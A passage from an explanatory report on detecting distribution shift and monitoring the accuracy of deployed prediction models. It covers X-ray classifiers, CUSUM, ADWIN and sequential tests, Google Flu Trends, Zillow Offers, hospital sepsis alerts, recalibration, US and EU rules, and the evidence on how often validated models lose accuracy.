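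Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, more directly distinguished detectable shifts from harmful ones. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran two public classifiers on the altered images. Tests on the networks' internal representation of the images raised an alarm for 97% of the combinations of classifier and alteration, compared with 52% for tests on the outputs. The researchers then changed the internal representation in a way that mathematically could not affect any output. Tests on the representation raised an alarm every time, while tests on the outputs never did.

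They also tried to predict how much each alteration would worsen the Brier score. Predictions based on the change in the average output probabilities were off by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.015 for assuming that every alteration did the average amount of harm. But the same measure predicted the loss of AUC less accurately than that assumption did. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses a test. Both classifiers had AUCs below the study's own minimum of 0.75, though two better ones gave similar results for the changes that could not affect the outputs.

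### Which failures would have raised an alarm

The table applies these findings to the earlier cases. Most of the answers are inferences from the kind of shift, because nobody ran these tests at the time.

| What changed | Case | Could a test without outcomes have raised an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Re-collected image benchmarks | Perhaps from lower confidence; networks could barely tell old and new CIFAR-10 images apart |
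| Inputs | X-ray models at new hospitals | Yes, but also for models that work well there |
| Inputs | New record software in Boston | Yes, immediately, because the old fields were empty |
| Mix of patients | Sepsis alerts during the pandemic | Yes, from the number of alerts |
| Relation of inputs to outcome | Flu Trends in 2009 | Perhaps, if Google had tracked the mix of searches |
| Relation of inputs to outcome | Flu Trends from 2011 to 2013 | Only for unusually many searches, which could also have meant more flu |
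| Relation of inputs to outcome | Electricity and epidemic forecasts | Not before demand or case numbers had changed |
| Relation of inputs to outcome | Credit scores during the pandemic | Probably not from the scores |
| Information missing from the inputs | Subprime mortgages before 2008 | Not from a change in what lenders left unrecorded |
| Price trend, and which owners accepted | Zillow Offers | Not from the homes' recorded features; possibly from the acceptance rate |
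| Nothing | Asthma in the pneumonia models; the labels and timing of Epic's first sepsis model | No |

A monitor could easily have raised alarms about the X-ray models, since a neural network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a monitor for a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The monitor detected sudden changes in the scanner's manufacturer and in patients' ages, and the model's AUC also fell. But if a hospital rejected every model that set off such an alarm, it could never adopt one from elsewhere.

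The seven-point rise in credit scores in 2020 would barely have moved the stability index. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 90 points, the rise produces an index of only about 0.006, far below the usual threshold of 0.1. Even if it had set off an alarm, the rise would have looked like an improvement in borrowers' finances. A lender could have learned more by counting the accounts marked "current" that were receiving no payments.

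Tests for distribution shift cannot detect a change in something nobody records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes this problem, where a model may work worse for a subgroup that no recorded attribute identifies. A test on homes' recorded features could not have shown whether Zillow was buying more homes with noisy neighbors.

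## Monitoring accuracy once outcomes arrive

Once outcomes arrive, a model's users can compare each prediction with what happened, and must decide how much error justifies an alarm. One large error may be due to chance, but a long run of small errors in the same direction can indicate a lasting fault even if no single week looks unusual.

### Adding up small errors

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a rule that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and that factories still use for quality control. If xₜ is the error in week t, the rule calculates

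Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

starting from zero, and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps ordinary random errors from piling up. Because the total never falls below zero, years of good results cannot offset the errors a model is making now.

The example below sets k = 0.5 and h = 4 and uses invented errors (estimate minus outcome) in units of their usual standard deviation. The model begins to overestimate in week 5.

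| Week | Error | Error minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No single error reaches two standard deviations, so a rule that flags only errors that large would have missed the change. The user keeps a second total with the signs reversed to catch underestimates as well.

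A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but delays detection. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about once in 340 weeks and takes about 8 weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces false alarms to about one in 930 weeks but increases the detection time to about 10 weeks.

### Learning the normal error rate from the data

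CUSUM requires the user to know how large the model's errors normally are. Two methods from machine learning estimate this as the results come in. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama et al., 2004) proposed the drift detection method, which tracks the share of wrong predictions so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. It also stores p and s from when p + s was lowest. The method gives a warning when p + s rises above the stored p plus two stored standard errors, and an alarm at three. Users can then train a replacement model on the cases between the warning and the alarm.

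ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, comes from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007). It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

√( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it discards the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step.

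The table shows roughly how many cases each method needs to detect that a model's error rate has risen from 10% to 20%, if errors occur at exactly those rates.

| | After 900 cases at 10% | After 9,000 cases at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Drift detection method | 230 | 610 |
| ADWIN, δ = 5% | 1,960 | 730 |

A long good record slows the drift detection method, because it averages new errors with all the old successes. Years of stable data had similarly slowed the French electricity model's Kalman filter. A long good record helps ADWIN, because ADWIN compares new results with old ones, and more old results make that comparison more precise. ADWIN's formula is very conservative, and practical versions use a tighter limit.

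### Looking as often as one likes

Suppose a hospital tests every month, at the 5% level, whether that month's error rate is higher than before. Even if nothing has changed, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that avoids this. It raises an alarm when

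lower bound on the error in use > upper bound on the error in the original test + tolerance.

The lower bound must hold at all times simultaneously, so its margin of error is wider than an ordinary one. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however often anyone checks. The tolerance prevents alarms over shifts that do little harm. The test works without assuming covariate shift or label shift, but it requires a limit on how large a single error can be, so it suits right-or-wrong answers better than financial losses.

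The size of the original test set limits how quickly this method can work. Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 test cases. A standard formula gives an upper bound of 14.3% on its original error rate. With a tolerance of five points, the method raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the error rate in use passes 19.3%. A model whose true error rate had risen to 20% could run for a very long time before triggering an alarm. With 10,000 test cases, the threshold would be 16.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter formulas, which reduce the gap between the measured error rate and its bound but don't eliminate it.

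If the error rate drifts over time, their test tracks the average since launch, so early successes again hide later errors. After 900 cases at a 10% error rate, a model would have to handle another 900 at 20% before its average reached 15%. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and act on the first alarm from any of them. The tester then controls the average time between false alarms rather than the chance of ever raising one.

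Conformal test martingales, which Vovk and colleagues developed, turn monitoring into a series of bets. A program ranks each new case by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and no betting strategy makes money on average. The probability that a bettor's capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20, so reaching that multiple justifies an alarm at the 5% level.

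Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a test reacts to any change, harmful or not. *WATCH* (2025) extends the method by weighting the cases so that a tester can allow for an expected change, such as a gradually aging group of patients, and test only for other changes. Other recent betting tests, which Zhang and colleagues review, monitor a model's current error rate instead of its average since launch.

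### Eight overestimates in a row

A much simpler rule, raising an alarm after eight overestimates in a row, would have worked on Google Flu Trends. If over- and underestimates were equally likely and independent, the probability of overestimates in all of a particular set of eight weeks would be (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. Someone who checked every week would wait an average of 510 weeks, or about ten years, to see such a run by chance.

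Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting August 21, 2011. The other eight weeks could split those 100 into at most nine runs, so at least one run lasted 12 weeks or longer. If the first eight weeks were all too high, the rule would have raised an alarm in October 2011, after a short wait for the CDC's figures and more than a year before the worst errors.

The same data can be treated as a series of weekly bets. A bettor who bets half their capital each week that the model will overestimate multiplies it by 1.5 when right and by 0.5 when wrong. After seven overestimates in a row, the capital is 17 times its starting value, and after eight it is 26 times, which exceeds the limit of 20. This calculation already accounts for checking the results every week.

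Both calculations assume independent errors, but Flu Trends' errors were autocorrelated. If over- and underestimates are equally common in the long run, but each week has a 90% chance of repeating the previous week's direction, the probability of eight overestimates in a row is 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or about 1 in 4. The alarm is then weak evidence of bias. The full series is still strong evidence, because even under these assumptions the probability of 100 or more overestimates in 108 weeks is less than 1 in 1,000.

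### Outcomes that arrive late

Flu figures took a week or two to arrive, but a credit score predicts whether a borrower will default within two years. If borrowers' behavior changes in January 2027, the lender will not have complete results for that month's loans until January 2029, and will have made two more years of loans by then. It can watch for early signs instead, such as payments 30 days late in the first six months, and compare each group of loans with older loans at the same age. This works only if early trouble still predicts default, which it may not have done during the pandemic payment pauses.

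The outcomes that arrive first can be unrepresentative. In its last full quarter of home buying, Zillow bought about three times as many homes as it sold. If attractive homes sell fastest, early resales make the purchase prices look more accurate than they were, because the homes Zillow overpaid for most are still unsold.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces missing outcomes with a program that estimates the model's errors. The method raises an alarm if the share of new cases with a high estimated error grows significantly. The estimates may become wrong after a shift, so the method shares the weakness of every test that uses only inputs. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needs true outcomes for only some cases, and these can arrive late and in batches, but it cannot raise an alarm before they arrive.

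### Outcomes seen only for some cases

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If a model wrongly rates a group as risky, the lender turns the group away and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

The missing applicants also distort the usual measures of accuracy. On the invented credit scale from the section on credit models, the AUC over scores of 600, 640, 680 and 720 was 0.69. If the lender accepts only applicants at 680 and 720, the AUC among its borrowers falls to about 0.58 because they are more alike, although the score is as good as before.

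Hospitals can overestimate an alert's sensitivity because doctors test some patients and not others. In the hypothetical hospital A from the first section, an alert catches 800 of 1,000 ill patients. Suppose the staff test everyone with an alert but only 10% of the others. They find the 800 and just 20 of the 200 that the alert missed, so the alert's sensitivity appears to be 98% instead of 80%.

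If the staff chose that 10% at random, the hospital can correct the figure by counting each of those 20 patients ten times. This correction doesn't work if doctors chose patients who worried them. Lenders can get similar evidence by accepting a small random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse, though this leads to more defaults.

### Outcomes that the model's own alerts have changed

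A correct alert can look like a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents the illness. In hospital A, 800 of 1,700 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 47%. If early treatment prevents half of those 800 illnesses, only 400 alerts appear correct, and the measured positive predictive value falls to 24%. Measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%. The model would appear to have deteriorated, even though it ranked patients as well as before and 400 people had avoided falling ill.

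The bias can also be in the opposite direction, as it may have been in the Houston study of Epic's sepsis model, where doctors could see the alerts.

Running a model silently, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's second version, avoids both problems until staff begin to see the scores. After that, the clearest evidence would come from withholding the alert for a random share of patients. Few hospitals could justify this for an alert known to save lives, but it is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the alert helps. A hospital that shows every alert has to estimate what would have happened without treatment, using assumptions it cannot fully check.

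### Recalibrating, refitting or stopping

The mildest response to an alarm is recalibration, which keeps the model and adjusts its probabilities:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk).

In the last years of the British heart surgery data, the average predicted risk was 7.6% and the observed mortality was 2.8%. Setting b to 1 and multiplying everyone's odds by about 0.35 would roughly remove the gap, and would lower a predicted risk of 20% to 8%. Recalibration needs relatively few outcomes because it estimates only two numbers. It leaves the ranking of patients unchanged as long as b is positive, so it could not have fixed the poor ranking that Epic's first model produced at Michigan.

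Hospital models often develop errors that recalibration can fix. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals and followed them for nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but all of them came to overpredict risk. Overprediction grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. In the Michigan study of gut infections, the Brier score worsened within a year. These results do not support a fixed expiry date for models, and the rate of drift depended on the type of model as well as the hospital.

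Refitting re-estimates all the model's weights, so the model can learn a new relation between inputs and outcomes. With few new cases, however, the refitted model can overfit and perform worse than the slightly outdated one it replaced. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) proposed a series of tests for choosing whether to keep the model, recalibrate it or refit it. Their procedure selects a larger change only when the new data clearly justify it.

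A larger sample does not help if treatment has altered the outcomes. If a hospital refitted its model to the 1,700 alerts above, the model would estimate these patients' risk at 24%. If staff then treated fewer of them, more would fall ill. The pneumonia models' rule about asthma was the same kind of error, but here the earlier model's success caused it. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a related feedback loop, in which clinicians' reliance on a model changes the data used to update it. They found that repeated updates could make the model worse.

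Reverting to a simple baseline is quicker than either repair if someone has been running the baseline alongside the model. In January 2013, health officials could have switched from Flu Trends to the CDC's two-week-old figures on the day Flu Trends' recent errors became larger than the baseline's. They would have lost some warning of fast growth.

Switching a model off makes sense when its errors do more harm than having no prediction. The CDC stopped posting COVID-19 case forecasts, and Zillow stopped buying homes. A hospital that turns off an alert system also loses its correct alerts, so it needs to decide beforehand who will check those patients instead.

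### What American banks and device makers have to do

On April 17, 2026, three US banking agencies replaced the model guidance that banks had followed since 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound practice includes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring the model as clients and markets change. If errors keep exceeding the bank's own limits, its options include recalibrating the model, redeveloping it, or applying an overlay, the kind of manual adjustment Zillow made. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

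The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies plan to request information about (KPMG, 2026). The agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

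The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has less settled expectations for medical devices that use AI. In August 2025 it issued final guidance for manufacturers that want advance approval of later changes to a model. Their plans for these changes should cover monitoring the model in use, including what triggers a response and how to return to an earlier version, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

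A broader FDA draft from January 2025 advises manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring how their devices perform after sale, as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports. In April 2026, the head of the agency's device center still planned to finalize it, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA had placed it on its B-list, for documents it intends to publish if resources allow.

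The FDA has also asked the public how to measure device performance in practice. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which closed on December 1, 2025, acknowledges that developers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. The document states that it is not guidance.

### The European Union's postponed rules

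The EU's written rules go further. The AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to actively collect and analyze performance data throughout each system's lifetime, according to the current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes that the listed uses include scoring individuals' creditworthiness.

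The amendment did not expressly postpone the monitoring duty. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, therefore lists the duty as having applied since August 2, 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But the amendment did postpone the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear what a supplier would have to do today.

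The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterward. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by August 2, 2030. A private company could therefore keep using an older model without these duties if nobody updates it, even though such models are the most likely to drift.

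### How many hospitals check their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a national survey of American hospitals, 71% of which used predictive models built into their record software in 2024. The table covers that 71%.

| | All or most models | Some or a few models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
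| Evaluated accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Evaluated or monitored after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that had evaluated the accuracy of most or all of their models was 63% in 2023 and later rose. A separate analysis of the 2023 survey, described by the University of Minnesota, puts the share that evaluated accuracy at 61%, probably because it leaves out hospitals that had checked only a few models. Hospitals with less money and technical expertise were less likely to evaluate the models they used.

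These figures probably overstate how much hospitals in general monitor accuracy. Only about half of the invited hospitals responded in 2024, although the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. The hospitals also reported on their own practice, and could count a single check after introducing a model as monitoring. Such a check would not detect a decline that began a year later.

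## How often validated models lose accuracy

Epic's first sepsis model, Flu Trends and Zillow Offers are well known because they failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a good record fails to carry over. That estimate requires a set of models chosen without knowledge of their later performance. Systematic reviews of external validations come closest, although they omit models that were never externally validated.

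### Reviews of external validations

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms from 83 studies. According to a trade press report, AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, more than 80% of the algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse. The researchers counted a drop of at least 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, as substantial.

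The first figure overstates the problem, because most algorithms would score lower in external tests even if all hospitals were identical. Suppose a developer builds five equally good models and publishes the one with the highest internal score. An external test then produces a sixth score. If the six scores differ only by independent chance errors, the external score will be the highest one time in six, so the published model will appear to get worse 83% of the time. The effect is smaller in practice because real candidates share a test set, which makes their errors correlated. Chance is much less likely to produce large drops. If each score has a standard error of 0.03, the same developer would see a drop of 0.10 or more only about 4% of the time, so the 24% figure is the more useful base rate.

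For models of heart and circulatory disease, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, found 2,030 external validations of 1,382 models, but 58% of the models had none. The AUC was lower than in development in 81% of the validations that reported it. They expressed the loss as a share of the model's advantage over chance:

loss = (development AUC − validation AUC) / (development AUC − 0.5).

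By this measure, a fall in AUC from 0.70 to 0.60 is a loss of 50%, as *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* explains. The median loss was 3.7% when the new patients closely resembled the original ones, 9.0% when they were somewhat similar, and 17.2% when they were only distantly related. A 17.2% loss would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.75. In slides from a talk hosted by OHDSI (2021), a health data research network, the speaker called the clinical significance of such changes "unclear".

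*Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* reviews 101 models, of which 81 had no external validation. When the others were externally validated, the median fall in AUC was 0.029, but individual results ranged from a gain of 0.044 to a loss of 0.290. Of the 32 validations, 24 did not check calibration.

That omission can hide a serious failure. *Validity of the models predicting 10-year risk of cardiovascular diseases in Asia* pools tests of several Western models on Asian populations. The table shows its results for two of these models, pooled with a method that ignores real differences between the studies.

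| Model | AUC, men | AUC, women | Observed / predicted events, men | Observed / predicted events, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham (coronary heart disease) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| SCORE | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

The Framingham model ranked people by risk slightly better than SCORE did, but it predicted four to six times as many events as occurred. It would still have come out ahead of SCORE in a review that counted only falls in AUC.

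### Models that get older

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, report that performance degraded in 91% of the cases they studied. They applied four standard types of model to 32 datasets, which gives 128 combinations. For each combination they ran 20,000 simulations, in which they picked a date at random, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model after a random delay dT. They measured aging by the ratio

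E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error and t₀ is the date of training.

The study does not support the claim that 91% of machine learning models go bad, because it gives no threshold for how far the ratio had to rise before a combination counted as degraded. In a separate analysis of two datasets, the researchers treat a model as accurate while the ratio stays below 2, but how much accuracy a model has lost at that limit depends on how accurate it was at first. If the spread of outcomes stays the same, doubling the error takes a model that explained 90% of the variation down to 80%, and one that explained 70% down to 40%.

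The datasets also cover only a few subjects. Fifteen are flight delays at American airports, 11 are share prices, four are waiting times at clinics and two are weather series from one city. A storm or a market fall can affect many of them at once. Some of the aging with share prices comes from the method itself, because a random forest averages past outcomes and so cannot predict a price above the highest in its training data. None of the datasets involves diagnosis, credit or images.

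The study is better evidence of how models lose accuracy over time than of how many do. Vela and colleagues excluded data with abrupt changes and models that performed poorly from the start, but some of the remaining models still deteriorated suddenly after a year of good results.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of six tasks that tests whether models trained on earlier years work in later ones. The first two columns of results below come from the same model, and the last comes from a model whose training data also covered the later years.

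| Task | Test cases from the training years | Later cases | Later cases, training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of students in yearbook photos | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Field of research papers, from titles | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

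The last column shows whether the later cases were simply harder. In five of the tasks they were not, because a model trained with later data did much better on them or nearly matched the original score. But for readmission, adding later data did not help, so we cannot be confident that outdated training data caused the drop.

The abstract of Yao and colleagues' paper gives an average drop of 20%, while the figures in its table average 11.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the starting scores. Neither average is a base rate, because the paper accepted only datasets in which performance dropped substantially, a sensible choice for testing remedies but one that excludes models that stayed accurate. Yao and colleagues also tried several dates for dividing earlier from later years and kept the one with the largest gap in performance. They left out a rainfall dataset because a model trained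 on earlier months was right 46.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% when trained on data from all months.

### Which shift does the damage in tables of data

Hospital records, loan applications and census answers come as tables. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied tabular data from different American states and on traffic in different cities. They examined 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, and found that concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of them.

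To separate the causes, they reweighted the cases from both places to a common mix of inputs,

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the input distributions in the old and new places. The weight s is large only for kinds of case that are common in both. If the model does worse in the new place even on this common mix, the relation of input to outcome must differ. A model that predicted incomes in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from concept shift. People with the same education and occupation presumably earn different amounts there, for reasons the census form does not record. Pictures are less prone to this problem because the label usually depends only on what is visible.

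In the one comparison over time, by contrast, a model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and concept shift accounted for only 13% of the loss.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), seems to contradict these results. They tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predicting sepsis, loan repayment and voting. Accuracy tended to fall more when the outcome's frequency changed more (a correlation of about 0.7), but the losses had no clear relation to concept shift.

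Much of the disagreement may come from definitions. Liu and colleagues divided every loss into covariate shift and concept shift. A pure label shift also changes P(y|x), as it did between hospitals A and B, so their method would count it as concept shift. The benchmarks also differ in that Liu and colleagues mostly compared places, while Gardner and colleagues often compared groups of people, such as patients with different insurance.

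Researchers also disagree about whether the model that is more accurate in its original setting will be more accurate in a new one, as was the case for ImageNet. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in the two settings, but they pooled all 15 tasks, and a task that is easy in one setting tends to be easy in others. Liu and colleagues compared models within one task at a time, as a buyer would. In their six natural examples, accuracy in the original setting explained between 4% and 75% of the variation in accuracy in the new one.

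TableShift, like Wild-Time, included only tasks on which models lost accuracy when the data changed. The losses in TableShift range from 1.25 to 34.49 points, with a median of 5.1, but because the tasks were selected this way, they can't be used to estimate how often models lose accuracy.

### Whether robust training helps

Some training methods aim to prevent these losses. Distributionally robust optimization, for example, chooses the model f with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions Q within a distance ρ of the training distribution P:

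minimize over f the maximum of E_Q[loss(f)], for all Q with distance(Q, P) ≤ ρ.

Robust training helps only if the real change is one the method prepared for. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025) compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of distributions and found that the robust methods did no better than ordinary training. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the size of the shift the robust methods were set to guard against.

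Gardner and colleagues found that robust methods narrowed the gap in accuracy between the original setting and new ones, but mostly by lowering accuracy in the original setting. Suppose an ordinary model scores 85% in the original setting and 78% in a new one, while a robust model scores 80% and 77%. The robust model has the smaller gap but is less accurate in both settings, so a buyer should compare models by their accuracy in new settings rather than by the gap.

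Results for data that changes over time are equally mixed. None of the 13 approaches in Wild-Time consistently beat ordinary training. One of them, elastic weight consolidation, limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. It gained five points on hospital readmission and lost ten on satellite images. Liu and colleagues had more success with data than with algorithms, and report that even a small set of labeled cases from the new place helps a lot.

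### How much a warning sign is worth

Suppose a warning sign is present in 80% of the models that fail and 50% of those that don't. If 24% of models fail, as in the radiology review, 1,000 models would divide as follows.

| | Fail | Hold up | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 192 | 380 | 34% |
| Sign absent | 48 | 380 | 11% |
| All models | 240 | 760 | 24% |

In odds, Bayes' rule gives

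odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (0.80 / 0.50) = 0.32 × 1.6 ≈ 0.51.

The sign raises a model's risk of failure from about one in four to one in three, so about two-thirds of models with the sign still work. Its absence is more informative because it cuts the risk by more than half. If only 5% of models failed overall, the sign would raise the risk to just 8%. A sign found in 80% of failures but only 5% of successes would be far more useful. It would raise the risk from 24% to 83%.

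Even real warning signs often fail to distinguish models that will lose accuracy from those that will keep it. The Framingham model and SCORE were both developed on other continents and then applied in Asia, but only Framingham predicted far too many events. In the aging study, a linear model stayed accurate for years on a dataset where a neural network began to fail after one year, so the data alone could not show which model would last. Opendoor faced the same adverse selection as Zillow but did much better in the summer of 2021.

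Reviewers can systematically check for poor research methods, which are a sign that a model may lose accuracy. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, found that models with a high risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers built them, ranked patients less well in validation. But the rating does little to separate good models from bad when almost every model is rated high-risk. In the gastric cancer review, 97 of the 101 models had a high risk of bias. If 24 of the 101 failed, and the four without a high-risk rating all held up, knowing that a model was rated high-risk would raise its estimated chance of failure only from 24% to 25%.

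Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Someone who investigates the 240 failures in the table will find the sign in 192 of them and may conclude that the developers ignored an obvious warning. Nobody investigates the 380 successes that also had the sign. A fairer test is to fix the list of signs in advance and have people look for them in both failures and successes without knowing which are which.

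### Which results get published

Publication bias can make estimates of how often models lose accuracy too low or too high. Developers are reluctant to report poor external results, which makes models look more reliable than they are. Independent researchers may find it easier to publish a striking failure of a widely used product than a routine confirmation, which would make models look less reliable than they are.

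Suppose 24% of all external validations show a large drop in accuracy. If developers publish 40% of the validations that show a large drop and 90% of the rest, 12% of their published validations will show a large drop. If outsiders publish 80% of the validations that show a large drop and 30% of the rest, the share will be 46%.

A newer review covers more recent models but has the same problem. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) included studies from January 2022 to June 2025, but only peer-reviewed ones that reported both internal and external validation. Any such count omits algorithms that nobody tested elsewhere, or whose developers did not publish the result. To include them, researchers would have to register each external validation before running it, so that others could see which results were never published.

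## What past success can justify

A base rate can tell a hospital how often models lose accuracy elsewhere, but the hospital has to decide about one particular model. If it relies on the model's track record, its argument runs as follows:

1. The model was accurate on past cases.
2. New cases are like the past ones in every respect that affects its accuracy.
3. So the model will probably be accurate on new cases.

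A track record is evidence for line 1, but line 2, the premise that future cases will be similar to past ones, needs separate evidence. The mathematics behind test scores cannot provide it, because the guarantee assumes that both sets of cases come from the same distribution. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that past experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, since any such proof would already assume it.

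A defender of track records can reply that some models have already survived changes, which is surely a reason to trust them through the next one. It is, but what counts is the number of changes, however many predictions the model made between them. Suppose a model has come through k independent changes of hospital or season without failing, and every change carries the same risk. The 95% upper limit on that risk is then

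1 − 0.05^(1/k),

which is 63% after three changes, 26% after ten and 12% after 24. A model with millions of correct predictions and three flu seasons behind it is in the 63% row. Even this calculation assumes that the next change will be of the same kind as the earlier ones, so the similarity premise has come back, only now it is about changes instead of cases.

Philosophers disagree about what a user needs besides the record.

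### Reliability without insight into the model

Nobody can check every step of a large computer simulation, so *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that people can be justified in believing its result without doing so. The paper adapts process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine, where a good cup today makes another good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable than if a bad machine made it by luck.

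In Goldman's version, the coffee drinker does not have to know that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and expect researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods they use to judge whether a simulation is reliable. They name four sources of reliability: checks of the code and comparisons with measurements, agreement among differently built models, a history of successes and failures with similar techniques, and expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021), arguing that a reliable algorithm can give doctors reason to trust its results even if nobody can explain how it reached them.

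Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He treats it as a propensity, meaning what the algorithm would usually do over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up. His main example of accuracy without reliability is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, it did no better than chance, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán, who calls work of this sort "just a bunch of data analysis", still rejects the network's output because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only faces.

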